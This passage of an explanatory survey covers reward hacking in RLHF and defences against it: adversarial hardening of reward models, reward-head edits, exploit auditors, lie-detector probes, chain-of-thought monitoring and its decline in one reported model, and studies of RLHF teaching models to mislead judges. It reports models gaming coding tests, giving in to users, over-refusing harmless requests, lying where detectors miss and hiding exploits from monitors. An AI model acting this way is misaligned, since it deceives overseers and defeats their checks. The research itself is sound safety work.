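3. Keep only the responses that R₁ rates above the starting policy's average for the prompt and on which the two reward models differ far more than usual.
4. Pair each of these with an above-average response from the starting policy, and label the adversary's response as the worse one.
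5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The adversary's reward in step 2 is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T, and R₁ − C otherwise

Here T is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and C is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12. At λ = 10, a response that scores 1 from R₁ and −2 from R₂ gets a reward of 21, while a response that scores 1 from both gets −9. R₂ needs a heavy weight because two reward models can disagree about *how* good a good response is, and those responses are useless as attacks. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%. When they removed the threshold T, it fell to zero.

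In a set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the attack succeeded every time on 128 held-out prompts. An attack counted as successful only if the response scored above average under R₁ but near the bottom of the starting policy's range under the gold model. A policy trained against R₁ for three times the optimal number of steps met this criterion 1.3% of the time, because its responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. The adversary therefore finds much worse failures than ordinary training reaches in that time, and some of them may not matter for the policy the developer wants to train.

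Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators agreed that the attack had produced a worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, from 50 samples per method. Each reward model had its own weakness. The AI judges were less consistent. One, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool AI judges too.

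Policies trained against the hardened reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained the usual way, but their best score was only slightly higher. The benefit is therefore mostly that training stays safe for longer, which suits a developer who wants to refit less often. The method takes about three times the computation, 672 GPU-hours against 224.

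Adv-RM needs no new human judgements, but without them step 4 has to assume that R₂ is right whenever the two reward models differ sharply. If R₂ wrongly scores a good response low, the new pair teaches R₁ the same mistake. The annotators' verdicts suggest how often that might happen, since about one attack in six for the 70-billion-parameter model did not produce a clearly worse response. The adversary also doesn't look for errors that both reward models share, because it gets no reward for a response that both overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the adversary's output.

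After two rounds the attack stopped working, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped training. This shows that the new reward model resists this adversary, but they did not test their hardened models against the standard attacks on language models, as Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

Tamber and colleagues study reward models together with the models that search engines use to rank passages. All of them give a text a score, and failure is easy to define: a worse text outscores a better one. Their training methods rely on the fact that certain edits should never improve a text, such as random typing errors, word swaps chosen to raise the score, or the insertion of an irrelevant sentence. For every text in a training batch they make an edited copy and add a penalty to the loss:

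w × max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

The penalty is zero if the edit lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, and w sets the penalty's strength. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), slightly shifts the words' numerical representations, rather than the words themselves, in the direction that most increases the reward model's loss. It then trains the model to score correctly despite the shift. None of this requires a judge, because any rise in score after a harmful edit is a mistake by definition.

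Tamber and colleagues tested the results by letting the attacker try 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates per text. They found that a reward model can look more robust than it is when the attacker has a smaller budget, so developers who read that a model survived an attack should consider how large the budget was.

Each training method generalised poorly to other kinds of attack. For example, training on word swaps left the reward model vulnerable to inserted sentences. Combining four methods (typing errors, chosen word swaps, insertions and PGD) could make the model more robust than any single method did, even against the attack that method targeted. The combination also improved accuracy on the ordinary scoring task, which is encouraging because robust image classifiers usually lose accuracy. When the researchers used the hardened reward models for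 RLHF, they saw less reward hacking and better policies.

### Editing the reward head

Retraining a reward model for every new exploit takes time and data. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing only the model's last layer, without any training. This layer, called the reward head, is a list of weights w. The score is the dot product w · h, where h is the underlying language model's final hidden state, also a list of numbers.

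The method starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one good and one "hacked", meaning that it looks as good but contains a particular flaw. For each kind of flaw, the researchers find the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked response. They subtract the good response's h from the hacked response's h and average the differences. The result is a direction v that leads from good responses to hacked ones. They then remove from w the part that points along these directions:

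w_new = w − α P w

P is the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the two entries of h measure substance and polish, and w = (1, 2). A good response with h = (3, 1) scores 5, and a hacked response with h = (2, 2) scores 6. The direction from good to hacked is (−1, 1), and the part of w along it is (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting α times this part from w gives the new weights. With α = 1 they are (1.5, 1.5), and both responses score 6. With α = 1.25 they are (1.625, 1.375), and the good response scores 6.25 while the hacked one scores 6.

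In general, among the pairs that fooled the reward model, the hacked response's average lead after the edit is (1 − α) times its average lead before. Removing the direction exactly (α = 1) therefore produces only a tie on average, and a developer has to set α above 1 to reverse the preference. The values that Liu and colleagues chose on separate development data ranged from 1.1 to 2.5.

RewardHackBench, a test set built to measure the effect, contains 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. Of these, 784 deal with law, policy and compliance. For those, two attorneys admitted to the New York Bar wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. Those hacked answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so length cannot explain the errors. The other 419 pairs come from an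 existing benchmark of general questions.

Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, chose the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. One 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly every time for one type, but only 21% of the time when the hacked answer left out necessary caveats. Size helped little, as the 20-billion-parameter model did worse overall than one with 3 billion and another with 8 billion.

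Liu and colleagues edited each reward model to correct its judgement of the three or four legal flaws it handled worst, using roughly 20 training pairs per flaw. On new pairs with the same flaws, the eight models' average accuracy rose from 62% to 86%, though the paper's summary gives a somewhat smaller gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on a mixture of general preference data and the benchmark's training pairs reached about 70%. The edit adds no computation when the reward model is in use.

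These results all measure accuracy on fixed pairs, and the creative-writing experiments showed that such accuracy doesn't guarantee better policies. The edit corrects at most four dimensions of the reward head, leaving hundreds or thousands that a policy could still exploit to get a high score.

### Exploits of a new kind

A defence built from known exploits is most useful if it also works on unknown ones. HARVE tested this directly by keeping all the general questions out of the editing, and editing out one kind of exploit did little against others. The flawed answers to the general questions were of two broad kinds: those that answered a slightly different question, and polished ones that contained errors. On the first kind, average accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, but three of the eight models supplied nearly all of that gain. On the second kind, it fell from 80% to 79%. The largest model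 got worse on both.

Tamber and colleagues found similar results for single training methods and better results for the combination. But the combination included most of the kinds of attack in their tests, so its better result is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of. Ensembles need no examples of exploits, and they can catch a new exploit as long as it does not work on every member.

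Go has a longer record of attack and defence. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes his team's attacks on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The team trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. An early form of the attack won 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but lost once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. A later attack of a different kind won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

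Gleave also reports that an adversary trained from scratch won decisively against the original KataGo after 0.3% of the program's own training time, but needed 6% against a version hardened by defensive training. The defence made the attack take twenty times as much training but did not prevent it. Go programs differ from reward models, and a KL penalty keeps an RLHF policy from searching as widely as this adversary. Still, the result is consistent with what Bukharin and colleagues measured, where hardening allowed two to three times as many training steps.

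Larger models may gain more from adversarial training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), another FAR.AI project, tested language models on tasks such as spotting spam when an attacker could add a few words to the message. Bigger models became clearly more robust if their training included attacks, but size made little difference otherwise. A developer therefore cannot expect size alone to make a reward model robust, at least against this kind of attack, though Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models held up better under ordinary optimisation.

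### How robust does the reward model need to be?

Gleave's post generalises from these weaknesses. Most plans for training advanced AI safely use one AI system, the helper, to train or check another. Reward models and AI judges are both helpers. Gleave expects helpers to remain exploitable, and a system that trains on a helper's scores has a direct incentive to exploit it. In a table of risks that he calls subjective, he rates RLHF as high risk for this reason and imitation of human examples as low to medium. He gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they will do so afterwards, and 35% that they never will.

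He accepts that refitting the reward model during training can correct it if the judges recognise the exploit and respond in time. But he worries that the policy will find exploits faster than people can supply corrections.

In a reply under the post, a commenter named Ryan argues that RLHF with regular refits does not need a robust reward model, because the reward model only has to be right about the responses that the current policy produces. Each batch of new judgements allows a little more optimisation before the next one. On this view, poor robustness only means that training takes more labels, and he understands that larger models need fewer labels. He regards RLHF as a fault-tolerant method that degrades gracefully. He also suggests that direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, should remove the problem altogether, but Rafailov and colleagues later found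 that these methods overoptimise too.

Gleave responds that "more labels" could mean vastly more. If the judges have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of labels might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, whereas it might grow only linearly if corrections generalise. In the exponential case, the developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

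Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten stylistic features can each be present or absent, a reward model overrates particular combinations of them, and correcting one error takes 40 comparisons. If each of the 1,024 combinations needs its own correction, the judges must supply about 41,000 comparisons. If the reward model learns about each feature separately, 400 are enough. With 20 features, the figures are about 42 million and 800. The disagreement between Gleave and Ryan is therefore largely about how well corrections generalise, which researchers can measure.

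The evidence so far favours Ryan for ordinary chatbot training. Refits improved Anthropic's early assistant and the policies of Wolf and colleagues, and they reduced the number of judgements Asghari and colleagues needed. Refits also train the reward model on the policy's own exploits, and larger models became more robust when they were trained on attacks.

His argument assumes that someone keeps supplying judgements. Many recent training runs use an AI judge with a fixed rubric, and the judge's errors persist throughout the run. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, exploitation of the weaker judge grew during training. Gleave's concern applies fully to such runs, and a more robust judge makes a large difference. It also applies to a helper that has to be right the first time, such as a detector that screens outputs in deployment.

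Gleave is also considering systems that must outperform the people who judge them. He expects current RLHF to rely mainly on abilities the model already has from pretraining, which may take few labels to bring out. Teaching a new ability beyond human level would take much more reinforcement learning. In his scenario, fresh human judgements then become too expensive, developers rely on the reward model for longer, and the policy exploits it. Ryan sees no particular reason for the trend in label efficiency to reverse. No experiment has yet tested this on a task where the policy far surpasses its judges.

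A second question is whether a temporary exploit does lasting harm. If a refit removes it completely, only some training is wasted. Ryan lists several ways an exploit could have lasting effects, including that a policy might first learn to deceive by practising on the reward model. As a precaution, Gleave's post suggests periodically resetting the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the latest reward model. The reward model can then miss an exploit at first, as long as it does not keep rewarding the same one. Comparing the policies trained on the newer and older reward models might also reveal exploits that nobody had noticed. Restarting in every round also worked best for Wolf and colleagues, though they did not test for deception.

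Resetting slows training, but a developer with a more robust reward model can reset less often. If an ensemble or adversarial training halved β in the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, each round could run to four times the KL divergence before the developer had to refit. Whether that is worth triple the computation depends on the price of judgements.

Neither approach helps if the exploit also fools the judges. Ryan's argument explicitly requires human judges whom the policy cannot mislead. If it can mislead them, refitting will reinforce the exploit instead of removing it.

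## Detectors that flag exploitation of the reward

A detector may catch an exploit that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores how good a response is, whereas the detector estimates how likely it is that the response got its score through an error in the reward model. The detector does not have to rank good responses, and it can use information that the reward model never receives. It also makes errors, so training a policy against it adds a second proxy objective.

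### What detectors read

The simplest detectors examine the finished output. They work with any model, but exploits that survive training against a reward model tend to produce output that looks good.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A detector can also read this "chain of thought", where a model sometimes writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI argues in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

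Probes are small classifiers that read activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites earlier probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The activations can come from the policy or from a separate network that reads the policy's output. Training the policy changes its activations, which may make a probe that uses them unreliable. If the separate network is frozen, training the policy changes the text it reads but not the network itself.

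### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1% of outputs are exploits, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of legitimate outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 exploits and 198 of the 9,900 legitimate outputs. Only 90 of the 288 flags, about 31%, are correct. That share would rise to about 92% if exploits made up 20% of outputs, and fall to about 4% if they made up 0.1%.

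How much these false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flags. If the detector serves as an alarm outside training, people have to examine each flag, and at five minutes each, the 288 flags take 24 hours. If a second detector confirms 90% of the real exploits that the first one flagged and only 5% of the false alarms, people examine about 91 flags, 89% of them real exploits, and the two detectors together catch 81% of all exploits. OpenAI layers its monitoring in a similar way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Activation probes come first, then models that review the reasoning and tool use, then agents that can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

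False alarms do little harm when the detector filters training data. Deleting all 288 flagged outputs removes 2% of the good data and cuts the share of exploits from 1% to 0.1%. But if the data will train a reward model, deleting the exploits throws away the examples that could correct it. It is better to send flagged outputs to trusted judges and keep their verdicts.

Training can also use a detector to penalise exploits. Suppose an exploit scores g points more than a legitimate response if it escapes detection, and P points less if the detector flags it. With a 90% catch rate, its average advantage is 0.1g − 0.9P, which is negative when P exceeds g/9. If the policy moves to exploits that the detector catches only 20% of the time, the average becomes 0.8g − 0.2P, and P has to exceed 4g. With a penalty of 4g and a 2% false alarm rate, legitimate responses lose 0.08g on average. Most of that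 loss falls on the ones that resemble exploits.

Optimisation tends to move the policy towards exploits that the detector misses. Suppose an undetected exploit scores 5 points above a legitimate response, the KL penalty has weight β = 1, and there are no false alarms. Without a detector, the ideal policy would raise the share of exploits from 1% to 60%. If a detector caught 90% of exploits at the start, and each caught exploit scored 1 point below a legitimate response, the share would reach only 13%, but the detector would then catch only about 2% of exploits. Scoring caught exploits 100 points below a legitimate response would still leave the share at 13%. A detector that caught 99% of exploits at the start would hold the share to about 2%, so in this example a better detector helps much more than a harsher penalty.

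### Training an auditor against a hacker

To catch exploits that the policy has not found yet, a developer needs examples of them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model, the Hacker, to find exploits in a frozen reward model, and another, the Auditor, to recognise them. The Hacker starts as a copy of the supervised policy and learns by reinforcement learning. Besides the usual KL penalty, its reward is

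r(y) + 0.5 × log A(y)

where r(y) is the reward model's score for response y and A(y) is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that y is genuine. The second term is zero if the Auditor is certain that the response is genuine and about −1.2 if it gives a probability of 10%. The Auditor is a network of 25 to 50 million parameters that reads the reward model's last hidden state.

For examples of genuine responses, the Auditor uses the preferred responses in the preference data, after a check against a measure of success for the task. Exploits are harder to label, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. The method therefore computes a suspicion score:

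S = (1 − C) × G

G is the Hacker's response's lead over the preferred response, divided by the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. C is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same direction as the preferred one does, and close to 0 if it differs in an unrelated direction. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's responses score 1, 2 and 4, then G = 2. In that case, S is 0.2 if C = 0.9 and 1.6 if C = 0.2. Only responses with a high S become training examples of exploits.

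The Hacker gets five updates for each Auditor update. After a warm-up, the Auditor updates only while the Hacker is fooling it on average. The Auditor also trains on stored exploits that it had missed, so that it does not forget them.

The developer then freezes the Auditor and trains the real policy on the reward r × A^γ, where γ sets the severity of the penalty. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. This method requires r to be positive. The Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point arbitrary, so r can be negative, and multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08, rewarding the policy for suspicious responses.

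Beigi, Jin and colleagues tested the method on three known problems: dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees, writing overlong responses, and passing visible coding tests without solving the problem. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training method | Gives in to the user | Average length (tokens) | Games the coding tests | Solves the coding problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
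| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Two other models, each with 7 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. The second-to-last row uses the Hacker's discoveries without the Auditor, so the difference between the last two rows measures what the Auditor adds. Beigi and colleagues attribute this difference to the Auditor checking continuously, whereas retraining the reward model is a one-time fix. That explanation is doubtful, because the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. The Auditor may have gained more from training against a Hacker that kept adapting to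 it.

On high-scoring responses, the Auditor misjudged between 4% and 9% of exploits and a similar share of genuine responses. At these error rates, only about one flag in ten would be right if exploits made up 1% of outputs. But in ordinary training runs, suspicious outputs came to make up 26% to 42% of the policy's responses, and at those levels at least about four flags in five would be right. The Auditor may do worse on responses less strongly selected for high scores. The paper also reports an AUC between 0.79 and 0.84. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response, and 0.5 is guessing. The error rates above would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests.

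The Auditor's skill transferred unevenly to other problems. When it trained on sycophancy (giving in to the user) and was tested on length, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75–0.77. Transfer to or from coding gave an AUC of only 0.55–0.62. The Hacker's exploits also transferred. Training it only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. A developer therefore cannot assume that an auditor will work on problems it wasn't trained on.

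The method needs access to the reward model's internals and assumes the reward model stays fixed. Refitting the reward model would change the hidden states that the Auditor reads, so the developer would probably have to retrain the Auditor each round. One full run took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. The method may also miss errors that come from the preference data, since those data supply its examples of genuine responses.

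### Recovering the reward from a trained policy

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for exploitation after training. It needs only samples from the model before and after RLHF and a few hundred known exploits. As in DPO, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. To estimate this reward, IR3 takes one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and fits a new reward model to pick out the trained model's response. With only one response from the starting model, this would be a Bradley-Terry fit in which the trained model's response always wins.

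IR3 next uses a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered score into parts that people can interpret. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Because the reward head is linear, the score becomes a sum of one contribution per feature. IR3 flags a feature if its average contribution on the known exploits is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, it would flag a feature that normally adds 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 on the exploits, which is three standard deviations above normal. In a test on length bias, IR3 flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

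Rank correlations between the recovered reward and five known reward models ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The total contribution of the flagged features separated exploits from other responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy score.

IR3 includes four ways to repair the policy, among them a penalty and a filter. The penalty method continues reinforcement learning on the recovered reward while penalising the flagged features. It cut the gap between the proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41, and refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The filter method draws 16 responses per prompt, picks the one with the best repaired score, drops it if the flagged features still contribute too much, and trains the policy to imitate the selected responses that remain. It cut the gap to 0.71 and refusals to 11.5%, using 5–10 GPU-hours instead of 20–50. Choosing the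 best of 16 applies at most about 1.8 nats of optimisation pressure, so the filter gives the policy much less opportunity to exploit errors in the repaired score.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds a flawed policy only after the developer has paid to train it. The method also needs known exploits, which limits its use against unanticipated ones.

### Lie detectors in the labelling step

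Cundy and Gleave tested a detector that decides which responses get a careful label. They assume that cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they do not notice the lie, while expensive labellers can recognise lies. They train the detector, a probe, on expensive labels for 5% of the data. Cheap labellers then judge the remaining data, except for responses the probe flags as suspicious, which go to the expensive labellers. The dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one prompt, an executive asks whether an app has had any problems recently, and the model can see a log entry about one.

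The researchers simulated the labellers' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labellers therefore choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which would require a gap of three points instead of two.) If the detector catches a share c of lies and the policy cannot tell which ones, a lie scores 2 − 3c on average, so honesty should score higher whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies.

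In the experiments, policies trained by reinforcement learning were mostly honest only if the detector caught more than about three quarters of lies. Below that level, more than 85% of their responses were deceptive, evidently because the policies had learned which lies the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of responses were deceptive, according to an AI judge that agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

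A strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of deceptive responses fell towards zero as the penalty increased. DPO helped too, keeping deception below 25% at realistic catch rates. It trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy gets no feedback on which of its own responses would get past the detector.

A developer can make a lie detector stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which it flags a response. At a 1% false-alarm rate the detector caught about 91% of lies, and at 0.1% it caught about 68%. If 1% of responses were lies, about 48% of flags would be correct at the first setting and 87% at the second. The second setting wastes less of the expensive labellers' time, but reinforcement learning with the default KL penalty produced mostly deceptive policies at that setting. Cundy and Gleave recommend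 a catch rate above 90%.

These results come from a single dataset, simulated labellers and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. It is unclear how the results would carry over to frontier models. Probes become more accurate as models grow, but larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Recent training runs for reasoning models also use weaker KL penalties.

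### Keeping some detectors out of training

Cundy and Gleave also recommend separate monitoring that is not used in training, to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its exploits instead of to stop using them.

In the earlier example, exploits grew to 13% of outputs despite a penalty. The detector used in training would flag about 29 exploits in 10,000 outputs after training, compared with 90 before, which looks like an improvement. A held-out detector that caught 80% of both old and new exploits would show the increase, going from 80 flags to about 1,060. This works only if the held-out detector does not share the training detector's blind spots. Two probes of the same activations may well share them, as ensemble members do when they come from the same pretrained model.

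A held-out detector still exerts some pressure if the developer uses it to decide which policies to keep. Suppose each training run has a 20% chance of producing a policy with a hidden exploit, the detector catches 90% of such policies and never flags a clean one, and the developer repeats the run until a policy passes. The chance that the accepted policy has the exploit is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. Rejecting whole runs exerts far less pressure than penalising individual outputs. The pressure grows if the developer keeps adjusting the training method until the detector stops flagging policies, because the adjustments may favour exploits that the detector misses.

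A detector kept out of training no longer reduces exploitation directly. In the same example, exploits would make up 60% of outputs without the penalty and 13% with it. *CoT Monitoring* calls the downside of not training directly on a model's reasoning a "monitorability tax". A developer with several detectors can limit this downside by training against some and keeping others out of training, preferably those hardest to replace.

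OpenAI now recommends a division of this kind. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of it. Graders should still penalise attempts to hack the training environment. A separate live monitor should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, and the system should be able to pause a run automatically.

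Keeping the reasoning away from graders removes one source of pressure, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and concludes that developers also need auditing methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

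The loss of monitorability makes other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This means Astra misbehaved about half as often if the monitor caught the same share of misbehaviour in both models, but about equally often if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. Other OpenAI evaluations also indicate better alignment, so the improvement may well be real, but the flag count alone cannot establish it.

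Developers have to measure a monitor's catch rate again for each new model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A simple way to estimate the catch rate is to plant known exploits among a model's outputs. If a monitor catches 90 of 100, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but it applies only to exploits like the planted ones.

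## Improving the judge when the labels themselves are wrong

When a policy can mislead the judges, refitting the reward model on their labels reproduces their mistake. Suppose judges compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one and prefer the wrong one 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the wrong answer a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The standard error is about 0.22 points with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000, so the extra judgements remove most of the model error but none of the label error. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 4,800. If the developer refits on that policy's outputs with the same judges, the wrong answer keeps its 0.85-point lead.

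Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiments is that label error is "not captured in the setting of this paper". Their curves show how far a policy can be optimised before it departs from the judge's opinion. If the judge is wrong, its approval can keep rising after the true objective has started to fall, and a developer who tracks only approval gets no warning.

### Approval without correctness

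Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this gap using human judges and tasks with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest of roughly 34 tests, because people in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

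They then paid 35 readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed:

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
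|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With two options, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and they argued consistently for wrong answers where the starting model had often contradicted itself. Their programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read. One of their programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. A detector based on probing, which had reached an AUC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, did little better than chance on these programs.

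Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages short. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right.

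In their full account on the ICLR Blogposts site, they repeated one setting, the passages with the general reward model. They switched to a newer policy model that could read whole passages, had it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again left out the text that had been missing, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They did not repeat the human study or the other two settings, though they found that training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

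The version of this critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that popular training software often cuts text short, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check long references either. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Their repeat of the experiment supports that doubt. The original result is better read as a case where the policy could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it.

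*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of models' disregard for truth, found that the share of responses with a perfect rating rose above 80% after RLHF, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common in a test set about a marketplace. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) warns that training a model directly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, gives it an incentive to manipulate the users most vulnerable to it.

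### Giving the judge an assistant

The repeat by Chandna and colleagues suggests giving the judge the information that the answer depends on. That is not enough when the judge lacks the time or skill to use it. Researchers call the search for better methods scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

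In the simplest method, a model writes a critique of the response, and the judge reads both before deciding. The output is an ordinary label, so the rest of RLHF stays the same. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are wrong, and an unaided judge approves half of the wrong ones and all of the right ones. With critiques, the judge approves only 40 wrong responses but also rejects 10% of the right ones, so total mistakes rise from 100 to 120. The new labels may still be better for training, because optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the judge wrongly approves, and there are now fewer than half as many of these. Wrongly rejecting right responses does little damage if the rejections are random, but if the critic always objects to the same kind of right response, the policy stops producing it.

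An early experiment suggests that even an unreliable assistant can help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult tasks while chatting with a language model that made mistakes. These people did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. But the model was not trained to win their approval. Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of critiques, debate and similar aids do not use the subtle, misleading errors that optimisation against a judge would favour.

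Recursive reward modelling repeats this assistance over several generations of models. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out the general research programme of learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it with reinforcement learning. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes the recursive version:

1. People judge a first agent's outputs without help, on tasks simple enough for them.
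2. A reward model learns from those judgements, and the agent trains against it.
3. The trained agent then helps people judge a second agent's outputs on harder tasks.
4. The second agent helps them judge a third, and so on.

To judge a long research report, for example, a person might have one assistant check the citations and another redo the calculations. The person still makes the final judgement, but bases it on the assistants' work. If the report needs 20 such checks and the assistants get each one right 98% of the time, they get all 20 right only 67% of the time. At 99.5% per check, the figure is 90%. An assistant's systematic errors also pass into the next reward model, and from there into the next assistant. Gao and colleagues mention recursive reward modelling as an approach to reducing the mismatch between labels and intent, but add that it has some theoretical limitations.

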